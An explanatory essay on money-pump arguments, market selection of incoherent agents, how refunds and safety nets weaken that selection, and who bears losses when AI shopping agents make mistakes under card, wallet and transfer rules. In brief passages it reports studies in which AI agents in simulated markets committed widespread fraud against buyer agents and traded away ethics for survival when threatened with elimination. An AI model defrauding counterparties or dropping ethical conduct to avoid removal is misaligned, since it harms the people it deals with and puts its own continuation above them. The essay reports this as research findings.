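# Relaxed selection and moral hazard when safety nets shield agents from their own mistakes

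## How losses are supposed to correct bad decisions, and what a safety net changes

In economics, a safety net is any rule or promise that moves the loss from an agent's mistake to someone else. The agent can be a person, a firm or a software program, and the safety net can be a shop's refund policy, an insurance contract or a government bailout of a failing bank. Societies build safety nets to spare people ruin, but the nets also interfere with a mechanism that economists rely on, in which agents that decide badly lose money and then learn, quit or give way to agents that decide better. Economists have studied this interference mostly in insurance and banking, and biologists study something similar in species that no longer face a danger their ancestors did. AI agents that buy, sell and pay on people's behalf raise the issue again, since somebody has to bear the losses from their mistakes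 too.

### An agent with circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers concert ticket A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap any ticket for one it likes better. It starts with ticket A and 30 dollars. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging a dollar each time. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new ticket to the one it holds. It now has ticket A again and 27 dollars. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the same three offers, and after ten rounds the agent has ticket A and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences but together cost it money for nothing.

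Such preferences are less strange than they look, because sensible-sounding habits can produce them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic takes the more prestigious post when the pay gap is small and the better-paid post when the gap is large. The academic therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. A corrupt dean exploits this circle to collect three $20 bribes, after which the academic is back with the original contract.

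Suppose a payment company reimburses the ticket agent for each dollar it pays the trader. After ten laps the agent holds A and its full 30 dollars, and its preferences are as circular as they were at the start, but the trader is 30 dollars richer and the payment company 30 dollars poorer. Without refunds the pump stops at the thirtieth swap because the agent is broke, whereas with them it can run until the payment company notices. If the trader has to return the money instead, the pump earns nothing and the trader has no reason to make the offers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who the loss-bearer is, meaning the party that pays for a mistake once every refund, contract and insurance claim has gone through.

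### Coherent choice and the argument from exploitation

An agent chooses coherently when its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes, so that no series of trades it accepts is certain to leave it worse off. The ticket agent does not choose coherently, because no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Much of the literature asks for more. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, weights the numbers by their probabilities, and has the agent pick the option with the highest total. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

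- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third option does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, the agent will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and keep Y when the chance of Z is high enough.

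The claim that exploitation pushes agents toward rational behavior has a well-known source in AI research. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who wastes time and energy driving in circles. Refunding the driver's tolls would not return the time. Adversaries have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take money from them, so other agents create pressure to behave rationally. In a less often quoted passage, Omohundro adds that economic competition only creates pressure to fix weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for every possible vulnerability and fix those that don't take too many resources.

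Foresight can protect an agent from the standard money pump, as Gustafsson grants, but not from one that makes its offers in a different order. In the standard version, an agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backward from the last one. It would accept the third trade and end up with A minus a fee, which it likes less than C, so it stops after the first swap and keeps C. In the other version, the trader first offers to leave the agent alone with A for a dollar, then, if it refuses, offers B for A, and, if it refuses again, offers C for A. The agent knows it would accept C at the last step, so at the middle step it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step it is therefore choosing between B and A minus a dollar. If its preference for A over B is worth more than a dollar, it pays, even though it knows every offer in advance and could keep A for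 free by refusing them all.

This argument has limited bearing on markets because Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and the book expressly does not aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. A claim about market pressure depends mostly on how often people meet such a trader, which is irrelevant to Gustafsson's argument.

The main objection is to the step from avoiding sure losses to maximizing expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem justifies this step and that the weak point is completeness. Consider someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who would still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the extra dollar would make an indifferent person choose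 the egg. A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping the owner's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the owner can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Having given up the egg, the owner then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. The rule blocks every money pump for completeness without ever making the owner act against a preference, and the owner still does not maximize expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely and proves that it is false in general.

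Thornley's rule does not help the ticket agent, because it works only if strict preferences are transitive. An agent that has swapped A for C and C for B has turned down A, and it likes both of its remaining options, B and A minus a dollar, less than A, so the rule forbids both. The weaker idea of coherence, which allows gaps in the ranking but no circles, survives the objection and is enough for asking what refunds do. Some departures from expected utility are deliberate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up continuity to describe a robot that is useful and still lets people shut it down.

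Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to use them and own the goods to trade, and swindlers usually find it easier to lie. Coherence also takes computation and engineering effort that could have gone elsewhere. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets while deciding by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like the ticket agent's even when every member's own ranking is consistent. Bales still expects some pressure toward coherence, strongest where exploitation is a serious risk, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes only that the pressure is greater than zero. If that is right, a fairly small change could determine whether coherence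 is worth the effort, and a refund shrinks a benefit that was often small to begin with without reducing the effort required.

### Incoherence in current AI models

Language models have inconsistencies of this kind. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening. The first two sum to only 0.7833, so a bettor could buy a bet on each, sell a bet on the combined event, and keep the difference whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the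 least. Nobody placed these bets, so no one lost money from the inconsistencies.

The evidence on preferences is mixed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models made circular choices less often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test, based on the principle that if a model prefers one outcome to another, improving the first should never make the model choose it less often. Each test curve followed one outcome through seven versions, from worst to best, and a single reversal counted as a failure. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of curves without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed on 74.3% with reasoning. The strictness of the test probably explains part of the disagreement between the two papers, but not why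 the smaller model did better.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a possible reason for the circular preferences. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several consistent rankings often explained the models' choices better than any single ranking. A model that mixes rankings this way would resemble Bales's company board, and a trader could use it as a money pump even though each of its rankings is consistent.

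None of these models became more or less coherent by losing money in a market. Developers also train for coherence directly, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes, for instance by rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty when it would otherwise guess. A refund to the user leaves that training unchanged but may affect the developer's reasons for paying for it.

### What a loss does

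Losing 3 dollars per lap affects the ticket agent in several ways, and a refund does not treat them alike.

The loss shows anyone who checks that the trades were bad, because the balance has fallen while the holdings are unchanged. It also gives the owner, who gets poorer with every cycle of trades, a reason to repair the agent or switch it off. Finally, it removes resources, so an agent that runs out of money stops trading whether or not anyone understands what went wrong.

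Refunding every dollar removes the reason to change and prevents the loss of resources. The information about the mistake can remain intact, since the ledger lists three payments, three refunds and the same ticket at the end. A developer could even use that ledger to train the next version of the agent not to trade in a circle, without anyone bearing a painful loss, but only if someone wanted to fix the problem.

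Each of these functions can also fail when there is no refund. A buyer learns from its losses only if it looks at the right thing. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI buyers dealt repeatedly with AI experts who knew more about the service on sale. The experts got away with widespread fraud because the buyers seemed to choose mostly by price.

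It is doubtful that a loss gives an AI agent itself any reason to change. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that seven models had consistent preferences (fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average), but it also reported a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. For now, it seems safer to look to the agent's owner or developer for the motive to change.

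The threat of removal may also affect conduct that has nothing to do with coherence. *MemeEconomy* (2026) studied whether AI agents investing in memes in a simulated market would trade ethics for survival. It traced their ethical failures mainly to the rule that eliminated agents, rather than to the reward or to threatening language. For human markets, List and Millimet's *The Market* (2008) draws a related distinction between the market as a catalyst, which makes individuals more consistent, and as a filter, which keeps their inconsistency out of aggregate outcomes.

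### Forms of safety net and their side effects

Safety nets differ in who pays and in whether anyone promised the money beforehand.

- With a refund, the seller returns the price and bears the loss.
- With a chargeback, a bank reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, usually at the merchant's expense.
- Insurance spreads the loss over everyone who pays premiums.
- A guarantee names a payer in advance, as when a deposit insurance fund repays the customers of a failed bank.
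- A bailout comes after the damage, often from public money.
- An implicit guarantee is a widely expected rescue that no law or contract promises.

Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears the loss and cannot fully observe what you do. The ticket agent's owner could buy software that catches circular trades, but has little reason to while a payment company covers the loss from each one and cannot see how the agent decides.

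Market discipline is the pressure that customers or creditors put on a firm by watching it and leaving or charging more when it takes risks. If a firm runs the ticket agent with its customers' money and those customers get every dollar back, they can stop watching the firm, and a more careful rival won't attract any of them.

Relaxed selection, a term from biology, is the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to maintain a trait. When refunds cover all losses, agents with circular preferences keep as much money as agents with consistent ones. If checking for circles costs a cent per trade, the agents that check end up with slightly less money.

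The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in an 1858 essay on money and banks that shielding people from the effects of folly serves in the end "to fill the world with fools", as quoted in This Is Common Sense's *Herbert Spencer*. His prediction assumes that nothing else sorts agents once they are shielded from those effects. But suppose another agent in the refunded market pays a dollar for a ticket it wants, claims the dollar back as a mistake, and keeps the ticket. It gets a free ticket each time, while the circular agent ends every lap with what it had at the start and the careful agent loses the cost of its checks. Selection therefore favors the new agent, which may be perfectly coherent, with a consistent ranking and a good grasp of the refund rules. For any safety net, we need to ask whether it stalls selection toward coherence or redirects it toward skill at living off whoever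 bears the losses.

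## Whether markets remove incoherent agents when nothing protects them

A safety net can weaken selection for coherence only if unprotected markets select for it. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the related question of whether markets remove traders with wrong beliefs. They have found conditions under which this happens, but beliefs can be wrong without being incoherent, and most of the theorems concern wrong beliefs rather than incoherent ones.

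### The selection argument

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists can predict how an industry will behave without assuming that anyone in it reasons well. Firms that profit, whether through foresight or luck, stay in business and others copy them, while firms that lose money disappear. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend floating exchange rates against the fear that speculators would destabilize them. Speculators who push a price away from its proper level must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually have to stop.

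Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One gambler knows this, and another believes the coin is fair. Before each flip, both put all their money into a common pool, betting on heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. After the flip, they divide the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the correct side. The ratio of the informed gambler's wealth to the mistaken gambler's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 on heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on tails. The average logarithm of that factor is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per flip. If they start out equal, the informed gambler typically has about 7 times as much money after 100 flips and more than 20,000 times as much after 500.

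The mistaken gambler is coherent, though, since nobody could make a Dutch book against probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The gambler loses money because of a false belief about the coin.

### What survival depends on

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a general version of the argument that applies to complete markets, where people can buy a contract that pays out in any future event. In such a market, whether a consumer survives depends only on beliefs and on the discount factor, which measures patience. Other things equal, the survivors are people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. Alvaro Sandroni had reached a similar conclusion in 2000.

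Patience affects who ends up with the money because impatient people save less. Suppose the informed gambler spends 5% of their wealth after each flip and the mistaken gambler spends 3%. The extra spending lowers the informed gambler's log wealth, relative to the mistaken gambler's, by ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.0208 per flip. This is slightly more than the 0.0201 gained from knowing the coin, so in the long run the mistaken gambler ends up with nearly all the money.

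How much an agent bets can also affect whether it survives in a market. Blume and Easley (1992) held saving rates fixed and found that wealth goes to those who maximize its expected growth rate. A coherent agent may have a different goal. If a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an agent that cares only about the expected amount of money will bet everything on heads at every flip, since each dollar bet returns 1.20 dollars on average. Its preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, but it loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, and its chance of still having money after ten flips is 0.6%.

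The market in these models therefore rewards accurate beliefs, thrift and moderate stakes, and a coherent agent can lack all three. The models also leave out incoherent agents, which matter most here. Every consumer in the 2006 model maximizes an expected utility, so none has the ticket agent's circular preferences, and we cannot learn from the theorem how quickly such an agent would go broke.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) comes closer to testing coherence itself, because it has Bayesian investors compete with investors who learn differently. It measures success by regret, the gap between an investor's growth in wealth and that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. An investor survives exactly when its regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. A learner whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time is excellent by computer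 science standards, but it vanishes against a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth. If the list narrowly misses the truth, the Bayesian vanishes instead. A Bayesian who makes tiny random errors when weighing old beliefs against new data also vanishes.

The last result is probably the best theoretical support for selection against incoherence, since those random errors are lapses in consistency and eliminate an investor however small they are. But a Bayesian who updates flawlessly from a slightly wrong list disappears too. How well an investor must do to survive also depends on how good its rivals are, so a market full of mediocre investors may not eliminate those who lapse.

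Real markets also fall short of the assumptions. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, the selection result can fail, and what people want from their wealth can affect who survives. In a later paper, Kogan and colleagues prove that selection works if people's endowments or their relative risk aversion are bounded, and that the result does not extend much further. In other cases, survival depends on how a trader's forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) shows that irrational traders can have a significant effect on prices even when they have almost no wealth left, so market selection may not make prices rational.

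When market selection does work, it ruins people financially. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to judge the welfare of people who disagree about the future, and use it to argue for restrictions such as borrowing limits in some circumstances. Such limits slow the transfer of wealth from people with false beliefs to people with true ones, roughly as a safety net does.

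### Exploiters who undercut each other

The ticket agent loses money only because the trader charges it a dollar per swap. A second trader could offer the same swaps for 90 cents, and the first could cut its fee to 80, and so on until the fee barely covered the cost of handling a ticket. If handling costs nothing, the agent can keep swapping forever without losing any of its 30 dollars.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a similar theorem for consumers whose preferences can conflict from one date to the next and who can be wrong about how they will behave later. In a competitive equilibrium, none of them makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, although a monopolist could exploit some of them. The theorem is about consistency over time, so it does not strictly cover the ticket agent, but the undercutting works the same way in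 both cases.

Transaction costs weaken this protection. According to the 2004 version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson, cycles of losing trades become plausible once trading is costly, but only for agents who misjudge their own future behavior. A software agent that pays a small network fee on each swap and does not foresee its next swap might fit that description. It would lose money in every cycle even if no trader profited.

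Competition among exploiters thus protects an incoherent agent much as a refund does, except that no one has to pay for it. It protects only against swindling, though, and agents can lose money in other ways. People who always plan to start saving next month may never fall for a money pump, but their wealth will shrink relative to that of their thriftier neighbors. Selection would then act on their low saving, and would act just as strongly on someone who saved little as part of a consistent plan.

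### What people learn when inconsistency costs them money

Losses can also change agents without removing them, and much of the direct evidence on how this affects coherence concerns preference reversal. Suppose one bet gives an 81% chance of £4 and another gives a 19% chance of £18. Many people choose the safer bet when offered both but put a higher price on the long shot. If someone prices the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3, a trader can sell them the long shot for £5, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for £3, leaving them with no bet and £2 less than they started with.

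Real stakes alone do not eliminate preference reversals, in which people's choices between bets conflict with the prices they put on them. Braga (2003) recounts in *Preference Reversal* that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear once people had a reason to think carefully. Instead, 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the stated prices among participants paid a flat fee, compared with 70% among those who played for real money. However, nobody in the experiment exploited these conflicts.

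Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, exploited participants whose choices and prices conflicted by putting them through cycles of losing trades. The participants quickly stopped giving exploitable answers and then applied the lesson to bets they had not seen before. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

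In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps through made-up examples, without taking any money from them, and the effect was similar. If that holds generally, people who get a refund with a clear explanation might still learn most of the lesson.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that any of this describes ordinary markets. Outside the laboratory, people meet transparent money pumps mostly in confidence tricks, which they avoid with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Ordinary markets also penalize only some mistakes. Someone who bids more for an item than it is worth to them but is outbid pays nothing, so they have no reason to bid differently next time.

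One experiment tested what people learn from repeated trading when nobody exploits their inconsistencies. In groups of five or seven, 175 students took part in six rounds of each auction for a safer £4 bet and an £18 long shot, then chose between the bets. Based on first-round selling prices, 49 students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and 10 did the opposite. With sixth-round prices, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total number of inconsistent students rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Based on buying prices, the total rose from 49 to 53.

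Experience seems to correct some inconsistencies but not others, since another anomaly did fade in the same auctions. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but by the sixth round this gap was no longer statistically detectable in market prices. A 2003 field experiment by John List had found something similar among sportscard traders, where the gap was smallest for those who had traded most.

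List and Millimet tested consistency more directly. They gave children and teenagers at a shopping mall 11 choices between bundles of juice boxes and bags of chips, and checked whether a single ranking could explain all of each person's answers. The answers were consistent for 66% of those who took part in the local sportscard market and 34% of the others. Since consistent children might be more drawn to trading, the researchers gave about $25 worth of cards to some of the non-traders, chosen by the hour of their visit. Seven months later, those who received cards and traded them averaged 2.85 violations of consistency, against 3.78 for those who received none and stayed out of the market. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), although List and Millimet report that the benefit of experience held up in models that adjusted for who chose to trade.

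They also set up bargaining markets in which every buyer had failed the consistency test. Prices became efficient after a few rounds, but sellers captured more of the gains than they did when the buyers were experienced and consistent. The buyers' inconsistency cost them money through worse deals, which are harder to notice than a money pump and harder to refund.

### Wealth and bankruptcy among language-model agents

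Qian (2026) observed wealth selection among AI agents in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds in a pool like that of the two gamblers. One copy saw the relevant fact correctly every time, another got a false reading 10% of the time, and a third got one 25% of the time. In all five runs, the copy with perfect information ended up with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

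The three agents were the same model, so this was selection for better information rather than better reasoning. Qian also ran a market in which two agents received identical signals and so should have ended up equally rich, but in two of the four usable runs they did not. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so one of them could go bankrupt permanently if random variation made it bet differently in a single round. When bets are that large, bankruptcy is a poor measure of which agent makes better decisions.

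Selection can still improve a population when the system repairs failed agents as well as removing them. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an economy of agents that bid for the right to work on the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward. All agents pay rent, and those with negative wealth go bankrupt. The system replaces bankrupt agents with amended versions and makes modified copies of rich ones. Only the instructions change, because all the agents run on the same frozen model. On mathematics problems, a population based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% correct to 43.9% on average and 57.0% in its best run. A single agent without the same restrictions scored 51.9%.

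On financial research questions, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 26.0% when the researchers switched off the process that introduces new and amended agents. In mathematics, average accuracy fell to 41.8% when they made survival harder by raising the rent tenfold, and to 40.9% when they made it easier by quadrupling the rewards. The economy rewarded usefulness on the task, and an agent could be useful there without having consistent preferences.

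Frontier models do have inconsistencies that selection could act on. Tests of their preferences gave mixed results, and Qian found that Opus 4.8's answers depended on whether it saw evidence all at once or piece by piece. Qian compared the model's beliefs after seeing several independent signals at once with the beliefs obtained by combining its separate answers to each signal. For a consistent reasoner the two should be equally informative, but they differed by up to 0.466 nats, about two thirds of the information in a fair coin flip. The betting market did not remove this inconsistency, and could hardly have done so, because every competitor was running the same model.

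### A market in which careless traders persist

So far the careless have either disappeared or learned. They may also settle into a stable share of the market, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*. Zhang's model has disciplined traders, who make up a share x of the market, and undisciplined ones, who follow emotion, rules of thumb or trends. Their returns are

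- disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R
- undisciplined: c + dx − κ_N

Here a and c are baseline returns, and κ_R and κ_N are each type's costs. The term b(1 − x) is what disciplined traders earn from the mispricing that undisciplined ones cause, so it shrinks as discipline spreads. The term dx is what undisciplined traders gain from the presence of disciplined ones, who keep prices reasonable and make it easy to trade. The type that earns more gains share as traders imitate it and capital flows to it.

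Disciplined traders have an advantage of θ = (a + b − c) − (κ_R − κ_N) when they are very rare. This advantage shrinks by (b + d)x as their share of the market, x, grows, and it reaches zero at x* = θ/(b + d). If 0 < θ < b + d, the market converges to x* from any mixed starting point. Zhang's numerical example sets a = c = 1, b = 1, d = 0.6, κ_R = 0.4 and κ_N = 0. This gives θ = 0.6 and x* = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so 62.5% of traders remain undisciplined indefinitely, even without a safety net. If discipline cost nothing extra, x* would rise only to 0.625.

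Zhang does not model refunds, so the following numbers are an extension of the paper. Suppose only undisciplined traders receive a refund worth 0.16. This lowers θ to 0.44 and x* to 0.44/1.6 = 0.275. Discipline becomes rarer but does not vanish, because it is more profitable when more traders are undisciplined. A refund of 0.6 would eliminate disciplined traders. Equal payments to both types would cancel out and leave x* at 0.375.

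Traders' returns also depend on who funds the refund. If the money comes from outside the market, both types end up with a return of 1.325, up from 1.225 without the refund, so even the disciplined traders benefit. If all traders share the cost equally, each pays 0.16 × 0.725 = 0.116. The mix of traders stays at the new level, but both types end up with 1.209, slightly less than without the refund.

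These numbers are illustrative, and no one has fitted the model to a real market. Its undisciplined traders also need not be incoherent, since a trend follower can rank outcomes consistently. The model is more useful for showing that the effect of a refund depends on how the two types affect each other. Zhang suggests that when many traders use similar data and models, their crowding may turn a relationship that benefits both types into one that harms both. With b = −1, d = −0.6, κ_R = 0 and κ_N = 0.4, a disciplined share of 0.375 becomes a tipping point, above which disciplined traders take over the market and below which they disappear. The same refund of 0.16 raises the tipping point to 0.475, so a market that starts with 40% disciplined traders would end up entirely disciplined without the refund and entirely undisciplined with it.

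## Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake

In the market model above, the effects of a refund depended on whether the money came from outside the market or from the traders themselves. When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, who covers the loss depends mostly on how the agent paid.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy two tickets for a concert on Friday, for at most 450 dollars in total. The agent buys two for Saturday, for 400 dollars in total. The venue's website listed the date correctly and the tickets arrive, but the buyer is busy on Saturday, and the tickets are nonrefundable and nontransferable. The concert sells out, so the venue could have sold the seats to someone else. Either the buyer loses the 400 dollars, or someone else must cover the loss.

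Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that payment systems can verify that a user allowed an agent to spend money, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. No rule yet settles who pays for that kind of error, so the existing rules for human buyers mostly apply.

### An ordinary card payment

If the agent paid by credit card, the buyer can seek a chargeback, which would take the 400 dollars back from the venue. The venue can contest it by sending evidence that the sale was proper.

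A claim by the buyer that the purchase was unauthorized would probably fail. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit cards, a payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the buyer can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or did not receive as agreed. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that in practice the merchant bears the loss in such disputes.

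Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Chargeflow sells dispute software to merchants, so it has a reason to stress their exposure, but Goodwin sells no such product. Chargeflow says the merchant loses unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the buyer's instructions. The venue can show only that its listing was right, so it would probably bear the loss. It may also have little evidence, because the device and browsing data that merchants usually rely on come from the agent platform's servers and contain nothing about the buyer.

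When a buyer disputes a purchase made by an AI agent, the dispute goes to the merchant of record, the business that sells the goods, takes the payment and handles refunds and chargebacks. The agent's developer isn't a party to the dispute. The seller remains the merchant of record under OpenAI's guidance for its checkout protocol and under the Universal Commerce Protocol, built by Google, Shopify and others.

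### A purchase the buyer approved in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched a payment feature for its agents on November 13, 2026, initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) adds that users deal directly with the businesses, which keep control over returns.

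According to Chargeflow, under the Wallet's terms OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share its records of the purchase. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and the Wallet must get approval again if an important detail changes.

If the screen showed Saturday's date and the buyer approved it anyway, the buyer probably bears the loss, because the venue has good evidence that it sold what the buyer agreed to. If the screen showed only "two tickets, 400 dollars", the dispute is much harder to predict. OpenAI's general terms also make users liable for the transactions that their dots, OpenAI's personal agents, make for them, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *openai service terms*.

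Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits such as an amount, a category or a period of time. A buyer who had authorized "concert tickets up to 450 dollars this month" would never have seen the Saturday date, so the venue would lose its best evidence and the buyer would have no chance to catch the mistake.

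### A registered agent under Visa's rules

Visa has had express rules for agent purchases since April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). Chargeflow reports that rule 4.1.23.10, in the October 24 edition, makes cardholders responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if they had made the payment themselves. People who buy tickets for the wrong day usually have no claim against the venue, so under this rule a cardholder whose agent makes that mistake would usually bear the loss.

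The buyer might still get the money back. Visa has no separate dispute procedure for agents and does not tell banks how much weight to give the rule, so the buyer can file an ordinary dispute and may win, leaving the venue with the loss. Visa's rulebook governs its financial-institution clients, so it affects cardholders mainly through their banks, and it cannot cancel cardholders' rights under federal law.

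The bank that issued the card could also end up paying. It usually carries the risk of fraud when a verified agent uses a token, a substitute card number issued by the network. The bank might therefore bear the loss if the buyer falsely denied authorizing any purchase.

Visa's rules require agents to buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and Visa can disqualify an agent's provider from its program, but disqualification does not repay the 400 dollars. Automatic checks might not have stopped the purchase. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, describes a Visa protocol that rejects payments beyond the limits a consumer has authorized, but a limit of 450 dollars would let this purchase through.

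### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express announced on April 14, 2026 that it would protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions for its Agent Purchase Protection:

- The card is a US credit card issued by American Express's own banking companies.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
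- American Express has received from the agent a statement of what the cardholder wanted to buy, which the cardholder has authenticated.
- The purchase deviates from that statement.
- The cardholder has already tried to return the purchase to the merchant, where a return is possible.

The protection would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges the cardholder incurred as a direct result of the error. American Express reviews each claim and may refuse those that are fraudulent or that involve a subjective or unverifiable request (its examples are "best" and "really nice"). The cardholder can still file an ordinary dispute. American Express can change the terms at any time and can suspend or limit purchases by agents.

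A buyer who authenticated a request for Friday tickets but got Saturday ones would have a strong claim, since anyone can check the date. If the buyer had asked for the "best" seats and disliked the row, they would probably get nothing. Approval screens could also undermine the protection, because if the buyer authenticated the final order for Saturday, the agent did not deviate from it.

American Express would bear the loss unless it recovered the money from the venue or the agent's developer. It has not said whether it would. It could charge them more easily than Visa could, because it is the card issuer, the network and the merchant's bank at once.

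The protection does not appear to be in force yet. American Express says it will offer it "in the future" and has yet to release full terms or a list of registered agents. ChatGPT Wallet became its first integration of this kind in November, but Chargeflow's guide, updated four days after that launch, still relies on the April announcement. According to the guide, nothing has been published on how merchants will be treated.

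Even if American Express's coverage were in force, it would probably not help the ticket agent with circular preferences. Suppose the agent's owner had authenticated a request to exchange tickets for ones the agent prefers, at up to a dollar per swap. Each swap would match the request, but together the swaps would waste money. The coverage would insure against errors that show up in a single purchase, and incoherence often shows up only across several.

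### Bank transfers and stablecoins

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, applies if the agent paid by bank transfer. It protects consumers against unauthorized transfers, but a transfer counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the consumer did not intend that transfer. Goodwin regards this as largely settled, with exceptions if the consumer had told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized or the bank had breached its own security procedures.

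FBT Gibbons is more cautious. It gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and describes such cases as a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed. On either reading, the concert buyer probably bears the loss unless the venue voluntarily gives a refund or the developer agrees to pay.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a website request payment in stablecoins and lets an agent sign and send the payment without human involvement. The payment settles at once, and neither the buyer nor the venue has a right to reverse it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transactions, but usually only when a court or government asks. The buyer would again bear the loss, but with no dispute procedure to use.

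### What each loss-bearer can select on

By default, the agent's developer does not pay through any of these routes. The parties that do pay have a reason to favor agents that make fewer mistakes, but they observe different things and can act in different ways.

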